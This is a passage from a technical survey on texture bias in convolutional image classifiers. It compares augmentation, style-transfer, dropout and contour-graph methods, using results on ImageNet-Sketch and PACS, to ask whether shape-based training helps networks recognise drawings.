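The penalty's much larger reported gain on PACS came mostly from a weak baseline. Wang and colleagues reported 64.1% on sketches for their best variant, compared with 54% for an AlexNet baseline. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) reran that setup in *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* and obtained 61.9% with the penalty and 59.4% without it.

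### Random convolutions

Xu and colleagues' own method applies a new filter to each photograph. A program picks a filter width k of 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels and fills the filter with random weights. Each colour value in the new image is a weighted sum of the red, green and blue values in the surrounding k × k square of the old image. The weights come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 / (3k²), which keeps the output in roughly the same range as the input. The image keeps its label.

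Shapes survive filtering because similar patches produce similar outputs, whatever the weights are. Two patches of a cat's fur still resemble each other, so the cat's body remains a fairly uniform region with an edge around it. The filter scrambles details smaller than itself, while a filter one pixel wide only changes the colours. Since the weights keep changing, no particular colour or fine pattern reliably indicates a cat.

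The researchers tested two versions. One leaves half of the images unfiltered, and the other blends every filtered image with its original in a random proportion. Both also use a consistency loss, which penalizes the network if its predictions vary across three differently filtered copies of a photograph.

| AlexNet training | Starting point | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, Wang and colleagues | not comparable with the baseline below | 12.04% |
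| Local-prediction penalty | trained network | 13.06% |
| Ordinary, Xu and colleagues | random weights | 10.28% |
| Random convolutions, half unfiltered | random weights | 18.09% |
| Random convolutions, blended | random weights | 16.91% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | trained network | 17.62% |

The two ordinary AlexNets differ by 1.8 points, more than the whole gain from the penalty. Random convolutions gain 7.8 points over Xu and colleagues' own baseline and would still gain 6.1 over the stronger one. They also match Stylized-ImageNet without using any paintings, even though the stylized network started from a trained network.

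Random convolutions raised shape bias from 25.4% to 48.2% in the half-unfiltered version and to 54.9% in the blended version. The blended version was less accurate on sketches than the half-unfiltered version, despite its higher shape bias.

Xu and colleagues then used these networks as starting points for PACS, with the same ordinary training for each:

| ImageNet training of the AlexNet | Photo | Art painting | Cartoon | Sketch |
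|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 60.1% | 64.1% | 55.3% |
| Random convolutions, half unfiltered | 84.5% | 62.6% | 66.1% | 69.2% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 85.3% | 65.9% | 65.4% | 65.8% |

Stylized-ImageNet helped more with paintings, and random convolutions helped more with sketches. This is roughly what we would expect if training on painted-looking images has a benefit of its own, mainly for recognising paintings. The networks also saw art from two or three non-photographic PACS domains during training, but this applies equally to every row.

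Results on cartoons improved by at most two points, although cartoons have flat texture. The greater difficulty may be their distorted proportions, which neither method trains a network to handle.

In another PACS experiment, Xu and colleagues applied the changes while training on PACS itself, starting from the ordinary AlexNet. Random convolutions, in the blended version without the consistency loss, raised accuracy on sketches from 55.3% to 69.7%. Random changes to brightness, contrast and saturation raised it to 62.4%, and converting all images to greyscale raised it to 60.1%. Changes to colour and contrast alone therefore produced about half of the gain from random convolutions, although they leave the fine pattern of fur or bark largely in place.

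### Colour distortion, blur, noise and cropping

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied simpler changes to photographs. They first checked whether CNNs have a built-in difficulty with shape. In one test, they trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to name either the large letter or the small one in images of a large letter made of many copies of a smaller letter. Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. The researchers concluded that texture bias comes mostly from the training data, and looked for ways to change the data.

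Random cropping is one cause of texture bias. Standard ImageNet training cuts out a random rectangle covering 8% to 100% of each photograph and enlarges it. A small crop of a cat may contain plenty of fur but no outline. Training on central crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%, though accuracy on photographs fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

The researchers also distorted colours, blurred images and added random noise, each time to half of the training images. They added these changes one after another:

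| Training of ResNet-50 | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | Shape bias | Shape accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.6% | 22.4% | 19.5% | 11.7% |
| + colour distortion | 76.9% | 28.1% | 25.8% | 15.3% |
| + blur | 76.8% | 29.0% | 30.7% | 17.2% |
| + noise | 75.9% | 29.8% | 36.1% | 20.1% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the image | 73.5% | 30.9% | 48.7% | 29.1% |
| + changes to 75% of images | 72.0% | 30.4% | 55.2% | 33.3% |
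| + three times as much training | 71.1% | 30.5% | 62.2% | 38.3% |

Colour distortion accounts for 5.7 of the 8.1 points gained on sketches but raises shape bias by only 6 points. The remaining changes raise shape bias by another 36 points but add only 2.4 points on sketches. These later changes may help with sketches more than that gain suggests, because accuracy on photographs falls by almost 6 points over the same steps. Even so, the large increase in shape bias had little visible effect on the recognition of drawings.

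This is more surprising because shape accuracy, which counts all cue-conflict images, also more than doubled after the first step. The networks may already have contained shape information but classified by texture when the two conflicted. Hermann and colleagues found that the later layers of CNNs contained more shape information than the networks' answers reflected. If so, learning to ignore texture would help with a cat with elephant skin, but much less with a line drawing, which has little texture to ignore.

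*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) confirmed across 86 networks that background texture affects shape-bias scores. This effect fits this account because the scores rose without any change to the networks.

It is less clear why colour distortion helps so much. Learning to do without colour helped only slightly in the distillation experiments, but colour distortion does more than remove colour. According to Hermann and colleagues' *Supplementary Material for “The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias”*, the distortion, when applied, removes colour entirely only 20% of the time, which comes to about a tenth of all training images. More often, it shifts colours and lighting at random. Black ink drawings on white paper have much starker contrast than most photographs, so training on images with unusual contrast could be part of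 the benefit.

Training on noisy images can raise a network's shape bias while lowering its accuracy on drawings. Noise raised shape bias more than any other single change that Hermann and colleagues tried. In Gavrikov and Keuper's measurements, a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images had a shape bias of 0.51 but recognised only 19.99% of the sketches, 4 points fewer than the ordinary network. Its accuracy on photographs was also 9 points lower.

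### DeepAugment and AugMix

Combining two augmentation methods, AugMix and DeepAugment, gives the largest gain without using art. AugMix applies random sequences of simple operations, such as rotating the image, shifting it or reducing its number of colour levels, and mixes the results with the original. It also uses a consistency loss like the one in random convolutions. DeepAugment, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced with ImageNet-R, passes each photograph through a network designed to reproduce or enlarge images, and randomly changes the network's weights and internal signals to distort the output.

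Gavrikov and Keuper measured ResNet-50s trained with each method and with both:

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.15% | 36.16% | 24.09% | 0.21 |
| AugMix | 77.53% | 41.03% | 28.49% | 0.30 |
| DeepAugment | 76.65% | 42.25% | 29.50% | 0.39 |
| Both | 75.80% | 46.79% | 32.62% | 0.52 |

The combination gains 8.5 points on sketches and 10.6 on ImageNet-R, the best results among the 48 networks in the study. Mixing in Stylized-ImageNet gains only 5.6 and 5.4 points. A general improvement in accuracy can't explain the combination's gains, because its accuracy on photographs fell slightly.

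In this table, shape bias and accuracy on drawings rise together, as the texture explanation predicts, but Hendrycks and colleagues took their results as support for diverse augmentation in general. A network trained on many kinds of distortion may classify unfamiliar kinds of image better, whether or not those distortions removed texture. Some of the distortions may also happen to resemble art. Reducing the number of colour levels, for example, leaves flat patches of colour like those in a cartoon or poster.

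### Adjusting the use of shape and texture to each image

In *Shape-biased CNNs are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2024) argue that suppressing texture everywhere is a mistake. They selected 64 animal and 64 artefact classes from ImageNet and trained networks on versions of the photographs that preserved mainly shape or mainly texture. For shape, they used edge maps and another contour-like representation. For texture, they cut each photograph into a grid and shuffled the pieces.

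Networks trained and tested on texture did better on animals than those trained and tested on shape (75% against 68%), but worse on artefacts (64% against 72%). Texture also helped when shape was unreliable. A network trained partly on shuffled pieces did better on all four kinds of blurred photograph than one trained partly on contours, although it did worse on average over 15 kinds of image damage.

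These results help explain why suppressing texture often lowers accuracy on photographs, but they don't show that texture helps with drawings, which contain little of it. If anything, the 68% for animals suggests that contours alone carry most of the information a classifier needs. Hand-drawn contours may carry less, as the doodles in Im4Sketch probably did.

Qiu and colleagues then built a network that adjusts its reliance on shape and texture for each image. Its shared body feeds three separate small classifiers, called heads. The first is trained with the AugMix operations that alter colours and is meant to rely on shape. The second is trained with operations that move or bend the image and is meant to rely on texture. The third is trained with all of these operations. Another component uses each image's features to set how much each head contributes to the final prediction.

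| Training on 128 classes | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.9% | 25.0% |
| AugMix | 36.3% | 36.4% |
| Three heads, all trained alike | 36.6% | 37.8% |
| Three specialised heads | 38.2% | 38.3% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 38.4% | 43.4% |

Most of the improvement comes from AugMix. Specialising the heads adds only 0.5 points on sketches and 1.6 on ImageNet-R, so adaptive weighting contributes little to the gain on drawings.

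Stylized-ImageNet is 5 points ahead on sketches, and Qiu and colleagues call this comparison slightly unfair because the dataset's artworks overlap in style with the test sets. But its lead on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, is only 0.2 points. If familiarity with art produced the lead on sketches, the drawings and prints among the artworks may have mattered more than the paintings. Full-strength style transfer may also remove more texture than AugMix does.

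### Widening the area a network combines

*Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (Sawada, Iwata and Okuda, 2026) changes the network instead of the images. It modifies max-pooling, a step in which a CNN keeps only the largest value from each small neighbourhood. The method spreads out the positions being compared, so that each output covers a wider area, and leaves all the learned filters unchanged.

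With the change, accuracy on drawings fell slightly, from 54.5% to 53.6% on 2,000 TU-Berlin sketches and from 70.8% to 69.2% on drawn anime faces. Spreading out the convolution filters themselves worked better, with 57.6% on the sketches and 75.1% on the faces, but this required a network trained on ImageNet with the wider filters.

These numbers are not comparable with those on ImageNet-Sketch. Sawada and colleagues retrained the last layer of each network on examples from the same collection of drawings, so they measured whether the network's features can separate classes of drawings, not whether a classifier trained only on photographs recognises a drawing.

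### What else could produce the gains

Paintings are not needed to produce gains as large as those from Stylized-ImageNet. Without them, ResNet-50s' gains on ImageNet-Sketch ranged from 3.8 points with texture swaps and shape labels to 8.5 points with DeepAugment and AugMix. But the largest gain is only about 16% of the ordinary network's 52-point drop from photographs to sketches, and some of that gain may have causes other than texture suppression.

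Better general training can also raise accuracy on sketches. Gavrikov and Keuper also measured a ResNet-50 trained with a newer standard recipe from the software library torchvision. It recognised 80.34% of photographs and 28.44% of sketches, a gain of 4.4 points on sketches, while its shape bias fell to 0.17. AugMix alone produced the same gain on sketches and raised accuracy on photographs by 1.4 points. If sketch accuracy rose with photograph accuracy at the rate seen with the newer recipe, general improvement would account for about 1.4 points of AugMix's gain on sketches. At the steeper rate seen between ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, it would account for about 3 points.

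Augmentation might also teach a network to use more of the available evidence, whether shape or texture. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*. Their program finds regions of a photograph, such as a swan's head, whose removal would push the network towards a wrong class, and fills them with blurred or averaged content. The network then trains on the altered image with its original label, so it has to recognise the swan from its neck or wings. A ResNet-101 trained this way on a small 200-class version of ImageNet gained 9.5 points on ImageNet-R. The method does not target texture specifically, although blurring a region removes its texture.

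The texture swaps give the clearest estimate of how much learning to name the shape helps with sketches, because the two networks train on the same images and only the labels differ. The shape-labelled network scored 3.6 points higher than the texture-labelled one on ImageNet-Sketch, which is about 7% of the 52-point drop. This estimate may be too high if the texture labels reduced accuracy, or too low because half-strength style transfer leaves some of the original texture in place.

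## Training on some PACS domains and testing on another

Shape-based training often produces larger gains on PACS than on ImageNet-Sketch. Several methods add more than 10 points on PACS sketches, while the best ResNet-50 in Gavrikov and Keuper's measurements gained 8.5 points on ImageNet-Sketch. PACS has only seven classes, and a rough outline is often enough to tell a guitar from a giraffe. The results also depend heavily on the training domains.

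Under the usual protocol, leave-one-domain-out, a network tested on cartoons has learned the same seven classes from sketches and paintings. A stricter protocol is to train only on the photographs and test on the other three domains, which *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) still does. This is a better test of the shape explanation because the network has had almost no chance to learn what drawings look like.

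Nam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Domain Gap by Reducing Style Bias*, trained an ordinary ResNet-18 under both protocols, starting from ImageNet pretraining each time:

| Training images | Art painting | Cartoon | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 64.1% | 23.6% | 29.1% |
| The three other domains | 78.1% | 75.1% | 68.4% |

Guessing would give about 14%, so the photo-trained network barely recognised cartoons. A network trained only on paintings labelled 62.3% of them correctly. The number of training images explains little of this difference, since PACS has 1,670 photographs and 2,048 paintings, according to *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (2020).

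Relying on shape does not guarantee that a network will recognise images in other styles. A network trained only on PACS sketches has to use lines and outlines. Nam and colleagues found that such a network recognised 54.5% of cartoons but only 35.6% of photographs and 28.0% of paintings. As in the STL-10 experiment with line drawings, what the network learned about contours in sketches transferred poorly to photographs.

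Results with two training domains also show how much training on drawings helps. In *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification* (2026), an ordinary network trained on paintings and photographs recognised 74.9% of cartoons. Replacing the photographs with sketches raised this to 83.0%. A method's gain under leave-one-domain-out may therefore come from better use of the drawings in the training set, regardless of how the method treats texture.

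### Informative Dropout

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Informative Dropout for Robust Representation Learning*, tried to suppress texture without changing the training photographs. Their method relies on the repetition in texture. A patch of fur looks much like the patches around it, while a patch containing the tip of an ear does not.

They measure this difference with self-information, the negative logarithm of an event's probability, which is high for surprising events. The patches near a given patch indicate what is likely to appear there. For a patch p, the method estimates

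I(p) = −log Σ exp(−‖p − p′‖² / 2h²) + constant,

where the sum runs over the patches p′ in a 7 × 7 grid of positions centred on p, ‖p − p′‖ is the difference between two patches, and h sets how similar they must be to count as alike. An identical patch adds 1 to the sum and a very different one adds almost 0. In an even stretch of fur the sum approaches 49. At the tip of an ear it is close to 1, because the patch matches only itself.

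During training, the network computes an output for each patch and then sets some of the outputs to zero. It picks them at random, with probabilities proportional to

exp(−I(p) / T).

If T is 1, the fur patch is about 49 times as likely to lose its output as the ear patch. A smaller T concentrates the dropped outputs on the most repetitive patches. A very large T makes all patches equally likely to lose their outputs, which is ordinary dropout, a standard way to stop networks from memorising their training data. The researchers apply the method to the early layers, then turn it off for fine-tuning and testing.

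The method also suppresses plain surfaces, since a blank wall is even more repetitive than fur. It tends to keep eyes and bold stripes, so it favours distinctive local detail as well as outlines. Shi and colleagues checked its effect by cutting test images into a 4 × 4 grid and shuffling the pieces. An ordinary network kept about 93% of its accuracy, compared with 80% for a network trained with Informative Dropout. The second network depended more on how the parts fit together, but it could still classify most of the shuffled images.

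Shi and colleagues then trained ResNet-50s on the PACS photographs alone. They compared their method with pretraining on Stylized-ImageNet, the repainted copy of ImageNet:

| Training | Art painting | Cartoon | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.68% | 34.34% | 36.73% |
| Pretrained on ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet | 72.80% | 40.04% | 58.70% |
| The same, then fine-tuned on ImageNet | 74.51% | 38.38% | 42.61% |
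| Informative Dropout | 74.07% | 41.40% | 54.31% |

Stylized pretraining gained 22 points on sketches, but Shi and colleagues suspect this is because some stylized images already look like sketches. Informative Dropout gained 17.6 points without any such images, so familiarity with drawings can't explain its gain. This result is some of the better evidence that reducing reliance on texture helps classifiers recognize drawings.

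Fine-tuning on ImageNet removed almost three quarters of the gain from stylized pretraining. This could mean that the network lost what it had learned about sketch-like images or went back to relying on texture. Gavrikov and Keuper measured a drop in shape bias after similar fine-tuning, which is compatible with both explanations.

### Why sketches gain most and paintings least

Informative Dropout eliminated 28% of the ordinary network's errors on sketches, 11% on cartoons and less than 2% on paintings. Sketches contain little except lines, so a network that relies more on edges is using the information available in them. Cartoons also have outlines, but their proportions are distorted, so learning to use the outlines in photographs would help only to a limited extent.

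Paintings differ least from photographs, so the cues that an ordinary network uses still work fairly well. Removing them may hurt accuracy as much as it helps. *Should Bias be Eliminated?* (2025) describes a method that uses domain-specific cues instead of removing them. The method's largest gain on PACS was on paintings.

These explanations fit the table, but other results from the same experiments complicate them. For ResNet-18, Shi and colleagues report a gain on sketches of 6.1 points in one table and 14.8 in another, so the size of the effect is unclear. The method also helped a ResNet-18 trained on sketches, raising its accuracy on photographs from 32.3% to 44.3%. Shi and colleagues connect this gain with shape, which is most of what a sketch contains, but a sketch has hardly any texture to suppress. Its most repetitive part is the blank paper, so the method may have helped by making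 the network ignore the background.

The choice of which outputs to drop seems to matter. In a different test, where networks had to learn each bird species from one example, ordinary dropout added 0.3 points and Informative Dropout added up to 2.7.

Shi and colleagues varied the strength of suppression by changing T and used errors on shuffled images to measure reliance on shape. As that reliance increased, accuracy on paintings, cartoons and sketches rose and then fell, peaking at a different level of reliance for each domain.

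### Randomising style inside the network

Nam and colleagues' own method, the style-agnostic network (SagNet), applies AdaIN inside the classifier. During training, the early layers process two images, and SagNet replaces the style of one (the mean and standard deviation of its feature maps) with a random blend of both styles. The later layers are trained to classify the result by its content.

A second branch of the network receives the opposite combination, the style of the first image with the content of the other, and learns to predict the first image's class. The early layers are trained to make this branch fail, so that style carries as little information about the class as possible. The branch is not used at test time.

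When the training images are all photographs, SagNet blends only styles taken from photographs. It still raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 64.1% to 69.8% on paintings, from 23.6% to 35.1% on cartoons and from 29.1% to 40.7% on sketches. As with Informative Dropout, exposure to art cannot explain these gains. They are small compared with the gains from training on other kinds of art. SagNet raised accuracy on cartoons by 11.5 points, while adding paintings and sketches to the training set raised it by more than 51.

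Unlike with Informative Dropout, accuracy rose as much on cartoons as on sketches, and it rose by almost 6 points on paintings. Nam and colleagues define style to include colour and contrast as well as texture. That could explain the gain on paintings, which often use different colours from photographs. But stylized pretraining also changes colours, and it slightly lowered accuracy on paintings in Shi and colleagues' table, so this explanation is incomplete at best.

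### Repainting the training images with one another's styles

*Frustratingly Simple Domain Generalization via Image Stylization* (Somavarapu, Ma and Kira, 2020) and *Rethinking Domain Generalization Baselines* (Cappio Borlino, D'Innocente and Tommasi, 2021) apply style transfer directly to PACS images, taking the styles from the training images. When sketches are the test domain, for example, a photograph of a horse may take on the style of a cartoon house, but never that of a sketch.

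The following results are for ResNet-18s trained on three domains and tested on the fourth. The number before each arrow is the accuracy with ordinary training in the same experiments. The style swapping results use Cappio Borlino and colleagues' version, which replaces 90% of training images with restyled ones.

| Method | Art painting | Cartoon | Sketch | Photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative Dropout | 77.9% → 80.3% | 74.9% → 76.5% | 70.2% → 76.4% | 96.0% → 96.1% |
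| SagNet | 78.1% → 83.6% | 75.1% → 77.7% | 68.4% → 76.3% | 95.4% → 95.5% |
| Style swapping | 77.3% → 82.7% | 73.9% → 78.0% | 67.0% → 81.6% | 95.8% → 95.0% |

Of the three kinds of art, sketches gain most from all three methods and cartoons gain least. Style swapping is by far the most effective method on sketches. Blending pairs of images without style transfer left accuracy on sketches at 66.6%, so mixing the domains is not enough to produce the gain.

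Somavarapu and colleagues restyled only 10% of the images and reached 83.2% on paintings, 78.9% on cartoons and 79.9% on sketches. Styles from a large collection of outside paintings gave almost the same average. Restyling images only within their own domain (photographs as other photographs, cartoons as other cartoons) still gave 77.8% on sketches.

They also varied which domain supplied the styles, which bears on whether the gains come from familiarity:

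| Test domain | All three | Photo styles | Painting styles | Cartoon styles | Sketch styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art painting | 83.2% | 83.3% | – | 78.2% | 79.8% |
| Cartoon | 78.9% | 78.8% | 78.5% | – | 77.6% |
| Sketch | 79.9% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 79.6% | – |

Cartoon styles helped most with sketches, and photographic styles helped most with paintings. The best styles came from the training domain that looks most like the test domain, as we would expect if familiarity matters. Two other explanations each fit only one of these results. Cartoon styles may help with sketches because they flatten texture most thoroughly, but photographic styles, which are full of natural texture, worked best for paintings. Photographic styles may help with paintings because they supply a wider variety of textures and so make texture a less reliable clue, but they worked worst for sketches.

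### Shape bias and accuracy on PACS

Somavarapu and colleagues also measured shape bias, using cue-conflict images whose shapes came from PACS sketches. They computed the score for each predicted class and averaged over the seven classes.

| Training of ResNet-18 | Shape bias | Accuracy on PACS sketches |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 5.2% | 65.7% |
| Flips, crops and colour changes | 8.6% | 71.9% |
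| The same, plus painting styles | 29.1% | 78.9% |

Shape bias and accuracy rise together across the three networks, and the researchers took this as support for the shape explanation, but three networks are too few to establish a correlation. The ordinary augmentations also account for almost half of the gain in accuracy but only about a seventh of the gain in shape bias. In Hermann and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet-Sketch, colour distortion similarly produced most of the benefit.

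The researchers then retrained the last layer of each network to name either the shape or the texture. Accuracy at naming the shape rose from 47% with no augmentation to 59% with painting styles, while accuracy at naming the texture stayed at 99% or above. The stylized network had kept its information about texture, gained some about shape, and apparently learned to give texture less weight when choosing an answer.

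As with Informative Dropout, too much suppression lowered accuracy. When Somavarapu and colleagues restyled all the training images as paintings, rather than a quarter of them, accuracy fell from 77.6% to 72.1% on cartoons and from 79.7% to 75.4% on sketches. Nam and colleagues found that strengthening SagNet's second branch kept raising shape bias on the original cue-conflict images, but accuracy on PACS peaked at a fairly low strength. They suggest that stronger settings make the network harder to train, so shape bias itself may not have caused the decline in accuracy.

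### Classifying from an explicit description of outlines

Narayanan, Rajendran and Kimia (2021), in *Shape-Biased Domain Generalization via Shock Graph Embeddings*, discarded the image's surface appearance altogether. Their program finds the edges in an image and joins them into contour fragments, typically 80 to 100 of them. It then turns these into a shock graph, a kind of skeleton.

If all the contours were set on fire at once and the flames spread at the same speed, the skeleton would be the lines where two fronts meet. In a giraffe's neck, flames from the two sides meet along the middle, so the neck becomes a long line. The graph also records how far the flames travelled to each point and how the nearby contours curve, which is enough to redraw the contours. A small neural network designed for graphs then learns to classify the skeletons.

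This network had no ImageNet pretraining, so Narayanan and colleagues compared it with image networks that also started from random weights. The table includes Self Challenge, the image method with the best average. During training, it hides the features the network relies on most so that the network has to learn others.

| Network, without pretraining | Photo | Art painting | Cartoon | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
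| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 50.80% | 29.10% | 39.20% | 24.00% |
| ResNet-18 with Self Challenge | 55.02% | 42.38% | 53.28% | 37.15% |
| Shock graph | 53.23% | 33.26% | 49.16% | 54.15% |

The shock graph scored 17 points higher than Self Challenge on sketches but lower on the other three domains. It did about as well on sketches as on photographs, which suggests that a description of contours can transfer from one kind of image to another with little loss of accuracy.

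Narayanan and colleagues attribute the weaker results on paintings and cartoons to the way artists depict texture. An artist may draw fur as short strokes, which the edge detector treats as contours, so they enter the skeleton along with the animal's outline. Sketches mostly lack texture, and in photographs it is easier to distinguish from shape. This account would also help explain why suppressing repetitive patches did little for paintings, although nobody has tested it by removing the strokes.

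The comparison favours the shock graph in one respect, because image networks normally need far more training data than the few thousand images in PACS. An ordinary ResNet-18 without pretraining averaged 15%, close to chance. With ImageNet pretraining, the same architecture recognises 67% to 70% of the sketches, compared with 54% for the shock graph.

Contour information can also supplement a photograph instead of replacing it. *Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization* (2024) added thinned edge maps to training on a single domain. This improved accuracy, especially on test domains without texture, and using edge maps at test time improved it further.

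### The tuned-baseline objection

Most of these gains were measured against a baseline that the same researchers trained. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, suspected that weak baselines were making specialised methods look better than they were. They built DomainBed, a program that trains and tests different methods under the same conditions. It tries 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, for each method and test domain. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

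Their baseline combines the images from all the training domains and minimises the average error, with no special treatment of domains or texture. A ResNet-50 trained this way averaged 85.7% accuracy on PACS, higher than any earlier published result they found. The previous best was 84.5%, from a shape-based method by Asadi, Sarfi and colleagues (2019) in *Towards Shape Biased Unsupervised Representation Learning for Domain Generalization*. The baseline scored 5.1 points higher than that method on paintings, 1.0 higher on photographs and 0.5 higher on sketches, but 1.4 lower on cartoons.

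Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit the larger network, stronger augmentation and careful tuning. They point out that specialised methods might improve with the same advantages, so this comparison alone doesn't show that they are ineffective. But when they ran eight such methods in DomainBed, none beat ordinary training by more than one point on average across the seven datasets.

SagNet was not among the eight, but other researchers later ran it in DomainBed. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) gives results for ResNet-18 with default settings, while *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* (2021) and *Fuse and Attend* (2022) give results for tuned networks. The table shows SagNet's lead over ordinary training in percentage points:

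| Comparison | Art painting | Cartoon | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiments, ResNet-18 | +5.5 | +2.6 | +7.9 |
| DomainBed, ResNet-18, default settings | +4.9 | −0.2 | +2.5 |
| DomainBed, ResNet-50, settings chosen on images from the training domains | +2.7 | −0.1 | +0.7 |
| DomainBed, settings chosen by holding out one training domain at a time | −2.1 | −1.4 | +2.4 |
| DomainBed, ResNet-50, settings chosen on the test domain | +0.9 | −0.1 | −2.0 |

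The lead on sketches shrinks from almost 8 points to between +2.5 and −2, and the lead on cartoons disappears. Many of these differences are within the measurement uncertainty. Methods unrelated to shape can produce similar gains. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), Fishr, which makes the variation in training gradients similar across domains, scored 1.4 points higher on sketches and 2.4 points higher on cartoons than ordinary training.

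How researchers choose the final network can matter as much as the method. When Somavarapu and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the test domain, instead of choosing it using images from the training domains, accuracy on sketches rose from 79.9% to 81.5%.

However, the tuned baseline already includes some of what shape-based methods do. DomainBed's standard augmentation changes colours at random and converts 10% of images to greyscale. Similar changes accounted for about half of the gain from random convolutions in Xu and colleagues' PACS experiment. A specialised method has less to add once the baseline has learned not to rely on colour. The benefit of colour changes also weakens the argument that reliance on texture, in particular, causes the failures on sketches.

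The objection is weaker against style swapping than against SagNet. With style swapping, Cappio Borlino and colleagues' ResNet-18 recognised 81.6% of sketches, compared with 79.1% for Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's larger, carefully tuned ResNet-50, although the ResNet-18's average over the four domains was 1.4 points lower. These were separate experiments, so they don't establish how much style swapping would improve a tuned ResNet-50.

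Cappio Borlino and colleagues also used style swapping to strengthen the baseline for other methods. Without it, four specialised methods beat an ordinary ResNet-18 by 1.2 to 3.3 points on average, but with it, all four did worse than ordinary training. Stronger pretraining may leave even less to gain from specialised methods, since *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) found that its own method added little to the largest web-pretrained models.

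None of the DomainBed comparisons trained on photographs alone. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz questioned whether a network trained only on photographs should be expected to recognise cartoons, and noted that in practice it would be easier to collect and label some cartoons. The gains from Informative Dropout and SagNet under the photo-only protocol therefore remain the strongest PACS evidence for the shape explanation, but they too need a better baseline. Shi and colleagues used only crops and flips as augmentation in their PACS experiments. If colour changes help as much with photo-only training as they do under leave-one-domain-out, adding them to the baseline could shrink the 17.6-point gain on sketches.

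Newer results from training only on photos are higher on cartoons but not on sketches. *Target-Oriented Single Domain Generalization* (2025) reports 75.3% on paintings, 52.5% on cartoons and 53.1% on sketches, compared with 74.1%, 41.4% and 54.3% for Informative Dropout. Its method uses a short text description of the test domain and learns partly from a model trained on both images and text, so it has information about drawings that a network trained only on photos lacks.

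## Comparing finished models that differ in shape bias

An experiment on a single training method cannot easily separate the effect of shape bias from the method's other effects. Researchers can also compare many finished networks to see whether those with a higher shape bias generally recognise drawings better. Gavrikov and Keuper did this with 48 ResNet-50s that had the same architecture and were trained only on ImageNet or altered versions of it.

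Of the 48 models, one had the original training, 15 had adversarial training, 12 used other kinds of augmentation, 10 used modern training recipes, six used contrastive learning and three used Stylized-ImageNet. The last kept random, untrained filters. All of them went through the same tests on the same computer with the same image processing. Such details can change the scores. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) found that blurring the test images steadily raised a finished model's shape bias without any retraining. Shrinking the images and enlarging them again had the same effect.

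Gavrikov and Keuper used Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the networks on two measures and compares the ranks. If there are no ties, it is

r = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of networks and d is the difference between a network's two ranks. The result is 1 if the two orders agree completely, −1 if they are opposite, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

Among the 33 networks without adversarial training, shape bias correlated moderately with a score the researchers call "concepts". Among the 15 adversarially trained networks, this score rose and then fell as shape bias increased. Shape bias also had a strong negative correlation with accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

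### Separating drawings from stylized photographs

The concepts score is the average accuracy on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and a 16-category version of Stylized-ImageNet. Including Stylized-ImageNet favours shape-biased networks, because it tests nearly the same skill as the shape-bias score. Both use style transfer to give an object a texture that doesn't help identify it, and both credit the network for identifying the object by its shape. Stylized-ImageNet also favours networks trained on stylized images. The network trained only on such images scored 90.88% on it, compared with 37.12% for the ordinary network.

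Stylized-ImageNet also influences the average most because its scores vary most, from 30% to 91%. Scores on ImageNet-Sketch range only from 17% to 33%.

Gavrikov and Keuper published every network's score on each test, so the correlation can be calculated separately for each. For the 33 networks without adversarial training, the results are:

| Test | Rank correlation with shape bias |
|---|---|
| Average of all three ("concepts") | 0.41 |
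| Stylized-ImageNet | 0.62 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.15 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.08 |

With 33 networks, a correlation below about 0.35 could easily be due to chance. The moderate correlation with concepts therefore comes mostly from stylized photographs. Shape bias alone is almost useless for predicting which of these networks recognises the most sketches.

### Similar shape bias, different accuracy

Individual networks show why the correlation is so weak. The last column gives accuracy on sketches as a share of accuracy on photographs.

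| Training | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Sketch / ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stylized images only | 0.81 | 60.18% | 40.17% | 30.09% | 0.50 |
| Adversarial, largest L2 budget | 0.69 | 56.14% | 33.09% | 17.24% | 0.31 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 0.52 | 75.80% | 46.79% | 32.62% | 0.43 |
| Noise | 0.51 | 67.22% | 36.64% | 19.99% | 0.30 |
| Ordinary | 0.21 | 76.15% | 36.16% | 24.09% | 0.32 |
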